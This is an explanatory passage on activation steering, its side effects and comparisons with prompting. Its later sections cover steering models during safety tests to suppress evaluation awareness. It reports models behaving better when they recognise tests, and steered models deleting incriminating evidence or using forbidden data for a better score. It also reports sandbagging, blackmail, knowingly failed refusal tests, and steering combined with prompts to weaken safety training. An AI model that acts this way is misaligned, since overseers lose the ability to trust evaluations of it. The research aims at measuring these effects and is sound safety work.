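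If a researcher knows which concept needs protection, the calculation is simple. In the earlier example, the steering vector $v$ had a cosine of 0.3 with another concept's direction $f$. The shortest change that moves the projection onto $v$ by 8 and leaves the projection onto $f$ alone is

$$\delta = \frac{8\,(v - 0.3f)}{1 - 0.3^2}$$

Protecting the concept lengthens the push by only 5%, from 8 to about 8.4. But later layers can still connect the two concepts. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personality traits in which making the steering vectors perpendicular did not stop the traits from interfering with one another.

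Protecting thousands of concepts this way would be impractical. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead give every direction a cost and look for the cheapest change that still reaches the target. They measure the cost of a change $\delta$ as

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta \qquad \Sigma = \text{average of } hh^{\top} \text{ over ordinary text}$$

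which is the average squared overlap between the change and the model's usual activations. Changes along directions that the model uses often or strongly are expensive, and changes along rarely used directions are cheap. ROME's matrix $C$ serves the same purpose for weight edits.

For example, an activation might have two entries that vary independently, with average squares of 4 and 1. Its projection onto the steering vector (0.8, 0.6) must rise by 2.6.

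| Change | Rise in the projection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight along the vector: (2.08, 1.56) | 0.8 × 2.08 + 0.6 × 1.56 = 2.6 | 4 × 2.08² + 1.56² = 19.7 |
| The cheapest change: (1, 3) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6 | 4 × 1² + 3² = 13 |

By this measure, the smallest change that reaches the same target is about a third smaller, because it relies more on the second entry. Nguyen and colleagues' full method, COAST, also keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine with the steering vector. No simple formula gives the solution under these conditions, so the method approaches it in small steps. COAST made the models 0.9% to 4% slower than they were without steering.

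If every direction is weighted equally, COAST reduces to rotating the activation straight towards the steering vector. Comparing COAST with this simpler rotation shows that the weights contributed little in these experiments. When four models were steered to answer requests they normally refuse, the weights changed the success rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points, averaged over many steering strengths. They changed average accuracy on six short benchmarks by at most about 0.3 points. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with simply adding the steering vector, but most of that gain probably comes from rotating activations instead of lengthening them.

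Nguyen and colleagues also report that their measure of side effects has a correlation with accuracy stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. They tested one model, steered with two methods at many strengths. Stronger steering increases side effects and lowers accuracy, so even a crude measure of side effects would likely correlate strongly with accuracy.

The benchmarks test only general specificity, and this kind of method can protect only what has been listed, either explicitly, as a set of features with an importance for each, which Nguyen and colleagues allow, or implicitly, through the text used to compute $\Sigma$. In the example, the change with the smallest penalty moved the second entry by 3 instead of 1.56. If that entry matters only in rare conversations, such as those with a suicidal user, a $\Sigma$ computed from ordinary text will give it a low penalty, and the method will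 put more of the change where a failure would be serious. A developer who foresees this problem can raise the penalty, but otherwise the score will improve even though the problem remains.

### What a clean test can show

A researcher can look for side effects without a list of behaviours by running the original and steered models on the same ordinary text and measuring how much their next-token predictions differ. Siu and colleagues used such a check to reject candidate directions, and without it entanglement often more than doubled. The check can detect a change that nobody has a name for, but it doesn't show whether the change matters, and it covers only the text it runs on. The directions that passed still shifted the models' political views and social behaviours.

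For a failure that graders can recognise, the number of tests sets a limit on what a clean result means. If a model fails at a rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 300 tests gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If 300 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound after $n$ tests without a failure is roughly $3/n$. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million conversations, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

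The tests also have to be independent. Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 test inputs. If success depended only on the jailbreak prompt, these would amount to 25 independent tests, and even zero failures would only put an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. After steering, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 93 on plain harmful requests but 27 when the same kind of request came with a jailbreak. Testing more plain requests would have made the first score more precise without revealing the second.

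## Checking whether the explanation improved control

An intervention can work even if the explanation behind it contributed nothing. For example, Meek and colleagues capped a model's activations to stop it cheating on programming tasks, but written principles in the prompt worked about as well. To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare the intervention based on it with alternatives that don't use it. So far, prompting and ordinary training have been hard to outperform.

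### A fair comparison

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for formality in a chatbot and wants to know whether the search was worth the effort. Each alternative in the table shares something with the steering vector made from that direction but doesn't use the explanation.

| Alternative | What it shares with the steering vector | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asking for formal replies | The goal | Nobody needed access to the model's activations |
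| Fine-tuning | The goal and the example texts | The examples were enough, without knowing what any part does |
| A vector found by optimisation | The examples, the layer and the operation | Knowing what the direction stands for made no difference |
| A random vector of the same length | The layer, the operation and the strength | The push worked by disturbing the model, whatever its direction |

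The researcher should test every method on the same task, with the same example texts and about the same amount of tuning. Tuning is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose someone tries 14 strengths for the steering vector but only one prompt, and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if the strength makes no difference, the best of the 14 scores will be about 0.085 too high on average. Measuring the final result on example texts that weren't used for tuning removes this bias.

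The prompt can be very simple. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains steering vectors, always includes prompting in its comparisons because prompting is flexible and easy. For instance, to make a model bring programming into its answer when a user asks how to make a cake, one puts a sentence before the question asking for references to programming constructs.

Effort and compute are harder to equalise because they depend on how people will use each method. One trained dictionary covers thousands of concepts, whereas optimised vectors need new examples and training for each concept. A prompt takes seconds to write, but the model has to process it in every conversation.

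### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering vector on one task. It took 500 concepts from the labels of published feature dictionaries and used GPT-4o mini to write replies that incorporate each concept. Together with ordinary replies, this gave 144 training examples per concept for less than one cent.

They used the examples to steer two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each concept they drew 10 everyday instructions, and used five to choose among 14 strengths and five to measure the result. Another language model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

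$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply with 2 points on two counts and 1 on the third scores 1.5, while a perfect answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most about one reply in six scored anything.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over both models and all layers.

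| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning with few trained parameters | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, another such method | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
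| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting's lead comes from the larger model. On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT both averaged 0.71. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68 there, though Wu and colleagues tried it on only 20 concepts. On the larger model, prompting rose to 1.07 while LoReFT reached only 0.77. If this pattern continues, prompting should have an even larger lead on current models, at least for concepts that a user can ask for in a prompt.

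How well a method detected a concept was only weakly related to how well it made the model produce that concept. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an unfiltered dictionary feature. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A word-counting method with no access to the model's activations detected concepts about as well as the selected features.

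The benchmark favours prompting in one respect, because every concept in it comes with a description in words, which is all that a prompt needs. Steering might do better with a trait that nobody can describe, or one that the model doesn't show when prompted. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the dictionaries' poor result to their automatically written labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. The main comparison includes no random vector as a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a score such as the probe's 0.098 reflects any control.

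### Better ways to find a vector

Wu and colleagues applied every steering vector in the AxBench table the same way, by adding a scaled vector to the residual stream at one layer. The vectors differ only in how they were obtained, yet their scores range from 0.026 to 0.543. A low score for the difference of means is therefore evidence against that way of finding a vector, not against adding vectors in general.

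Hewitt cites three studies, including *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026), as evidence that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and have fewer side effects. But training a vector doesn't guarantee good steering. The worst method in AxBench also used a trained vector, but it was trained only to make the example replies more likely. ReFT-r1's vector was also trained to detect the concept, and Hewitt's training penalizes changing the model's predictions too much.

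Dictionary features have also improved. In layer 31 of the larger model, the features that Arad and colleagues selected for their effect on the output scored more than three times the 0.140 in AxBench. Most of that increase also appeared in their rerun without any selection. Prompting still scored more than twice as high as the selected features.

Optimised vectors can beat prompts on some tasks, as Meek and colleagues' vector narrowly did at reducing cheating. That vector gave the best control in their experiment, even though it was harder to interpret than their difference-of-means vector.

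*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that a vector can work well without being *the* direction for a behaviour. It built vectors from the same data with seven types of prompt. No type was consistently better, but the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86. How well steering worked depended mainly on the behaviour, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with all of them. With every type of prompt, the effect varied a lot from one test question to the next.

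### Steering summaries

In AxBench, a reply can score well even if the steering made its facts wrong, as long as it is fluent and follows the instruction. Summaries allow a stricter test, because anyone can compare them with the original text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) tested whether steering could change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. The study used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

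Each steering vector was a difference of means from 100 pairs of texts. The comparison method was an instruction added to the request for a summary, for example to emphasise optimistic viewpoints. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, this instruction raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, where 0 is neutral. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2.

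Steering could change the sentiment much more than the prompt did, but strong steering damaged the summaries. Above a strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the intended tone, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, probably because a text can be simplified without changing its facts. At even higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering vector. The prompts hardly affected quality.

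Both methods worked better on larger models, where they were about equally strong, but prompting improved more with size. This fits AxBench, where prompting pulled ahead on the larger model.

Combining prompting with steering gave the best trade-off. With Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 moved the average sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5. The prompt probably makes part of the change in a way that the model learned to handle in training, so less steering is needed. But above a strength of 1, the combination lowered the quality of one Qwen model's summaries more than steering alone did.

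Combining prompting with steering can also weaken safety training. Steering alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that reduced much of the text to repeated insults. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, combining a prompt with moderate steering made the summaries far more toxic without destroying the text.

Braun and colleagues used automatic measures of quality, which may miss subtle invented facts, and they did not test fine-tuning or optimised vectors. Their results support trying a prompt first and adding mild steering if the prompt is too weak, but they don't show that a difference of means is the best vector to add.

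### When an accurate estimate misguides control

An explanation may also let researchers measure something inside the model and use that measurement to decide how strongly to intervene. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) defines an "observer" as any method that estimates an internal state or predicts an intervention's effect, and judges observers by the decisions they lead to. An observer can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions.

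Suppose a researcher wants to bring the model's formality to a level $y^*$. A probe estimates the current level, the researcher adds a push in proportion to the remaining gap, and the two steps repeat:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + K\,\hat e_t\,d$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, $K$ sets the size of the push, and $\hat e_t$ is the gap between $y^*$ and the probe's estimate after $t$ steps. A push of size 1 raises the probe's estimate by $g_E$ and the true level by $g_T$. If the estimate and the true level both depend linearly on the activations, the true gap after $T$ steps is

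$$e_T = \hat e_T - \rho\,(\hat e_0 - \hat e_T) - m_0$$

$$\hat e_T = p^T\hat e_0 \qquad p = 1-Kg_E \qquad \rho = \frac{g_T-g_E}{g_E}$$

The first term, $\hat e_T$, is the remaining gap as measured by the probe, and the bracket is how much the gap has closed by the same measure. The bracket contributes only when the true level and the probe's estimate respond to a push with different strengths, since otherwise $\rho$ is 0. The starting error $m_0$ is the true level minus the probe's estimate before any push.

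Take $K = 0.35$, an expected response $g_E$ of 0.85, a starting gap of 1 and a probe that is exactly right at the start, so that $m_0 = 0$. Then $p$ is 1 − 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.7025, and after 15 steps the probe shows a gap of 0.7025¹⁵, or about 0.005. If the true response is 30% larger than expected, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the true gap is

$$e_{15} = 0.005 - 0.3 \times (1 - 0.005) - 0 \approx -0.29$$

The probe's reading puts the model almost exactly at the researcher's target, but the model has actually overshot the target by 29% of the original gap.

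| Steps | Gap shown by the probe | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.613 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.029 | −0.262 |
| 15 | 0.005 | −0.293 |

After four steps, the true gap was almost closed, but the probe still showed a quarter of the gap, so the pushing continued. More steps would only bring the true gap closer to −0.3.

A probe can fail like this even if it never makes a mistake on ordinary text. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two entries of the activation, the true level of formality is $1.3h_1$, and the probe computes $h_1 + 0.3h_2$. If the two entries are always equal in ordinary text, the probe is always right there. Now let the steering direction $d$ be (0.85, 0). A push of size 1 then raises the estimate by 0.85 but the true level by 1.3 × 0.85 = 1.105, as in the calculation above. The estimate rises too little because the push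 changes only $h_1$, and the probe is accurate only when the two entries are equal.

Erramilli proves that, in the linear case, a probe needs to be right only at the starting point and along the directions in which the intervention can move the activations. A less accurate probe can therefore be better for control if its errors are confined to other directions. Researchers can estimate how the target actually responds by making a few small trial interventions, provided they can measure the target independently, such as through human ratings of how formal the text is.

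Since transformers aren't linear, Erramilli checked the equation on small two-block ones trained from 12 different starting points. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors and had the right sign in 96% of conditions. These models computed a single number from two yes-or-no inputs, so the equation may be less accurate for a language model.

### Choosing which heads to remove

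Researchers often choose an intervention once instead of adjusting it step by step. Erramilli tested such choices on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The task was to choose which attention heads to remove so that the right name's lead over the wrong one would shrink by a set amount, such as one logit. The candidates were 13 heads from the published account of the circuit, including the Name Movers and their backups.

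One observer predicted a set's average effect by adding up a separate effect for each head. Another used the number of heads from each group and allowed for interactions between groups, such as a backup head mattering more once the Name Movers are removed. On held-out sets, the second observer's average error was 0.395 logits, versus 0.486 for the first. But when each observer picked the set whose predicted effect was closest to the target, the second observer's choices were only 0.1% better, a difference well within the noise.

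A set can have the right average effect and the wrong effect on every prompt. Erramilli scored each choice by its action loss, the average distance between the effect on a prompt and the target. Suppose the target is to lower the lead by 1. One set leaves the lead unchanged on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, so its average effect is exactly 1 but its loss is 1. Another set lowers the lead by 0.8 on every prompt, so its loss is 0.2. Someone who knew the exact averages and chose by them would pick the first set. In GPT-2 small, choosing this way would have found the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

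Erramilli then trained an observer to predict the loss directly, using the same measurements and features as one that predicted the average effect. On 512 new prompts, with a target of one logit, it cut the loss by 18.5%, from 1.093 to 0.891. The average effects of its sets were further from the target, but their effects varied much less from prompt to prompt.

Removing no heads would have given a loss of 1, because the effect would have been 0 on every prompt. The choices based on average effects were therefore worse than leaving the model alone. With a target of half a logit, even the observer trained on loss did 46% worse than no intervention. Erramilli had chosen the one-logit target after a pilot in which the method looked promising at that target, so the 18.5% does not hold for every target. In a similar experiment with eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B, training on loss reduced the loss by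 8.9%.

A more detailed description of the circuit did little to improve the choice of heads. In an earlier round on GPT-2 small, giving the loss-trained observer terms for pairs of heads improved its choices by about 3%, which could have been chance. The published explanation did make the search manageable by narrowing it to 13 heads, which have 8,192 possible combinations, compared with about 2 × 10^43 for all 144 heads.

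### Whether control needs understanding

One good argument for expecting control to come from understanding is that a test covers only the cases someone thought of, while a complete explanation would also cover the others. For example, it should predict that steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests also makes jailbreaks work more often. AxBench can't refute this argument, because nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model to include in the comparison.

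In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems. It recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends developing more complex methods only after these have failed.

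Much of the team's case comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For most of 2024, it judged them by how well they rebuilt activations with few features. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. The team learned more from tests on actual tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built from autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

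The Google DeepMind team's main example of success is a safety test in which Anthropic steered a model with a vector from a single pair of prompts, despite having a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Dictionary features did no better in that test. Google DeepMind still treats reverse engineering as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by the same kind of practical results.

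A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important science rarely starts from a plan for its use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever understands intelligence from first principles. History has examples of both kinds of progress, so this exchange doesn't settle how to divide research effort.

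*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific objection. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, and researchers then compare them with prompting and fine-tuning, which take fewer. Research continues on whichever methods win these comparisons, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This is a fair criticism of judging interpretability by AxBench alone, but a measurable task can also test understanding. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal had to find it.

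Anthropic's team, previously the best-known supporter of the ambitious approach, has also changed course. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the team's earlier aim as fully understanding how networks work by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. About a year before the update, the team began focusing more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

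Lindsey's reasons concern detecting and investigating problems more than steering. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its output and written reasoning may miss more. Several AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They can't learn that from a prompt, even one that steers the model as well as a feature does.

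Hewitt advises researchers to expect that any intervention may have complicated effects on a network, and to rely on strong evaluations rather than on appealing ideas about how networks represent things. One reason for this advice is the single vector that steered towards four tasks. The results from AxBench and GPT-2 small also support following it today, because neither a direction's accuracy as a detector nor an accurate forecast of average effects was a reliable guide to which interventions would work. Still, evaluations can test only a small sample of possible inputs, and an explanation may suggest which ones to test.

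### Prediction, diagnosis and narrower edits

Even if control based on an explanation does no better than a prompt on the task itself, the explanation may help researchers predict what happens in new cases, find the cause of a fault, or make an edit with fewer side effects. Researchers need to test each of these benefits separately.

Researchers can test an explanation's predictions by writing down what should happen in cases they haven't tried, then comparing the results with those of a simple rule. Google DeepMind suggests predicting which minimal change to a prompt would stop a model from acting deceptively, or building by hand an input that should fool it. The record is mixed. Causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, but the downstream connections that Goel and colleagues studied helped somewhat in predicting which of several similar features would change an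 answer. Erramilli's equation predicted errors well, but only after the true response had been measured with small trial pushes, so it extends measurements to new cases rather than replacing them.

Diagnosis matters most when the output doesn't reveal the cause. If a model answers a question wrongly, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or something else may have kept it from giving the right answer. More training on the facts would help in the first case but might not in the second. Goel and colleagues investigated how "harm pressure" affects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering a single feature raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Such a large gain from one feature suggests that the model already had the knowledge. To measure how much the diagnosis helped, one could compare this result with prompting the model to pick the correct answer, and with steering equally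 active features that the investigation had not singled out.

A comparison of side effects is fair only if both interventions change the intended behaviour by the same amount, because a weaker intervention usually has fewer side effects. Suppose an edit based on an explanation and a prompt both reduce flattery by half, but the edit changes 3 of 50 other behaviours and the prompt changes 12. The explanation may then have been useful. The edit would also need to have fewer side effects than the prompt under jailbreaks and in other languages, where the largest side effects of steering have often appeared.

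Explaining an edit can also help researchers improve it. When GPT-6 Astra changed the weights of a small Qwen model to make it better at mathematics, many people saw a new kind of programming in which a language model reasons directly about another model's weights. Wang and colleagues showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering,

$$h' = h + (s\cdot h)\,v$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction and $s\cdot h$ sets the strength for each activation. Once they had written it this way, they could see that $v$ and $s$ have different jobs, one setting the direction of the push and the other deciding how strong it should be. They kept Astra's direction for $v$ and trained a new $s$, which made the edit more effective. They did not need an account of how the Qwen model does mathematics.

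## Steering a model during safety tests

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation where it could get away with misconduct, such as deleting files that incriminate it. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and called it its most aligned model yet. But Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

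Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions this. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or drop the ones that models recognise as tests. Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaves out the full results for three families of tests because the model recognised them so often. Testers can also steer the model by looking for directions that represent this recognition, subtracting them while the model runs, and repeating the test. If the model then misbehaves more often, recognising the test may have been suppressing that behaviour.

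### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document describing the model and its tests, reports an experiment of this kind with 14 directions. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic chose four of these because they had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. It found the other six less systematically, such as by checking which features were active when the model said it was being tested. The last four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

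Only two of the 14 directions came from prompts about testing an AI. Most of the others concern fiction, dreams or fakery, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream".

Anthropic subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, while the model worked through 100 honeypots, scenarios that offer a chance to misbehave. The researchers chose by hand how strongly to subtract each direction, aiming for the largest visible effect without much damage to the text, and a classifier removed garbled replies. They repeated the experiment with two other sets of scenarios.

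| Scenarios | Unsteered replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The model gave one reply to each honeypot scenario, so the most effective directions changed the outcome of 8 or 9 scenarios out of 100. Most directions changed five or fewer. All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often.

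Ten random features, at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the chosen features did something that most features don't. But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions, ten random draws would still miss them all about one time in 18. The random features also matched the size of the chosen features but not that of the vectors from prompt pairs, which varied, so the control doesn't strictly apply to those vectors.

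Even with the most effective direction subtracted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering. Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the newer model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that much of the improvement is genuine. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and some directions raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's.

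In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been sharing trade secrets with students, and the model can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. With one of the two testing directions subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This change suggests that the model had originally refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. However, the steered model deleted the files without discussing it, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may simply have made it reason less well.

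A second experiment is harder to explain as poor reasoning, because the model clearly understood the rule it broke. Another model improvised longer scenarios, and in one of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter when some of the data was marked "do not use". Without steering, Claude left that data out. After Anthropic subtracted the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, Claude wrote that using the data violated the policy, but used it anyway to get a better score.

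Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. It took 1,000 of the earlier snapshot's replies to the honeypots and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted which replies were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so these features explain little of the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour.

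### A model whose untested behaviour is known

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, nobody knows how the model would have acted in the same situation if it had believed it was real. Hua and others got around this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026) by training a model to behave differently under test. They used a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters and a harmless habit, writing type hints in Python code. (Type hints are optional notes that say what kind of value a variable holds.)

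Hua and others first trained the model on documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means it is being tested. They then had it write code in test settings and trained it further on only the replies that contained type hints. The finished model used type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

They built the steering vector from the original model, before either training stage, by contrasting prompts that describe a test with prompts that describe real use. The vector therefore could not contain anything about the new habit. Adding the vector made the trained model write code as it would in deployment, even with the cue present. A real tester is in a similar position, having to find a direction for test recognition without knowing how the model's behavior changes when it does not detect a test.

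The experiment is still easier than a safety test. Steering counted as successful if the model stopped writing type hints, but damage to the model can also make it lose a recently learned habit. In a safety test, steering has to bring out an organised action that the model was holding back, and damage is less likely to produce that. The model in the experiment also recognised tests by one artificial cue, while a model that has learned to recognise them by itself may use many.

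*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses another case with a known answer, a model told to hide an ability. The model scored 58.6% on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge normally and 15.6% when prompted to underperform. Testers can therefore judge a vector by how much of the 43-point loss it recovers. But the questions have four options, so a vector that made the model guess at random would raise its score to 25%. That would recover 9.4 points, over a fifth of the loss, without revealing any knowledge.

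### Later system cards

When training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed material that resembled honeypots because it suspected this material of teaching the model to recognise tests. The model mentioned tests less often at first, but by the end of training it did so about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then repeated the steering with new vectors, including one averaged over the prompts of Hua and others. It applied them at the middle layer with a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's output strange.

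The effects were smaller. In the improvised scenarios, the vectors raised misaligned behaviour modestly, and random features also raised it, but by less. In a separate test, some of the vectors slightly raised the rate of blackmail, while random features did not. On tests of flattery and of going along with a developer who wants to mislead users, several vectors made the model worse, some made it better, and random features sometimes changed the scores by as much. Anthropic inferred that recognising a test affects this model's behaviour less than it affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but warned that the vectors and tests differed between the two models.

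A small effect could also mean that the vector stopped the model from mentioning the test but not from recognising it. Anthropic raised this possibility for some of the directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main sign that steering worked is that the model mentions tests less often, which would happen even if it still recognised them. In that case, the model will keep behaving well and the test will look reassuring. Testers could check for this by reading the steered activations with a method that wasn't used to choose the vector.

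By 2026, researchers could look for a model's unstated awareness of being tested with the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic applied them to Claude Mythos Preview at the start of each reply. In scenarios that didn't mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real programming work by Anthropic's staff, seven of about 2,700 turns showed it.

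In one of these scenarios, a user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, but the descriptions of its activations characterized the exchange as a safety evaluation. These descriptions are limited evidence, because a second detector, built from a difference of means, agreed with them only weakly.

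The steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview used an early version of the model and three vectors, one each for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Anthropic built control vectors the same way from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are better controls than random features because they differ from the three test vectors only in subject. Subtracting the three test vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

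In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. It described the effects on behaviour as modest so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes another use of the same reading tool. A Claude model reviews conversations that monitoring has flagged and looks for places where the monitored model's activations differ from what it said. The review found a pattern in which the monitored model believes an environment is fake and knowingly fails a test of whether it refuses.

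In the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that awareness affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of conversations reached that score, up from 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1, but that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

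This loss matters because a judge that reads descriptions of activations and connects them to an action is inferring from what was active at the time, which is the kind of evidence that steering was meant to test. Anthropic can now detect unstated awareness far better than it could in 2025, but detecting it more often doesn't measure how much less safe the model would be without that awareness.

### What a rise in bad behaviour can mean

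Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 scenarios, but in 8 of them after steering. That 8% may be close to how often the model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real, or it may have one of several other causes.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the model | Random or neutral vectors of equal size, and tests of ability | The control vectors do the same, or ability falls |
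| A related concept, such as fiction | Several directions from independent sources | Only the directions that share that concept have an effect |
| A general loss of caution | Scenarios that the model doesn't take for tests | Behaviour gets worse there too |
| Recognition had been holding the model back | Realistic tests without steering | The unsteered model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test |

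Random vectors are the most common control. Without them, all of the rise in the improvised scenarios in Claude Opus 4.5's results would have looked like an effect of awareness. Ability checks test more directly whether steering has damaged the model. Anthropic found no significant change in Claude Opus 4.5's score on questions about laboratory biology when it applied its steering vectors. That made damage less likely, and it was also weak evidence that the model had not been hiding knowledge of the subject. Filtering out garbled replies, as in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, catches only the worst damage.

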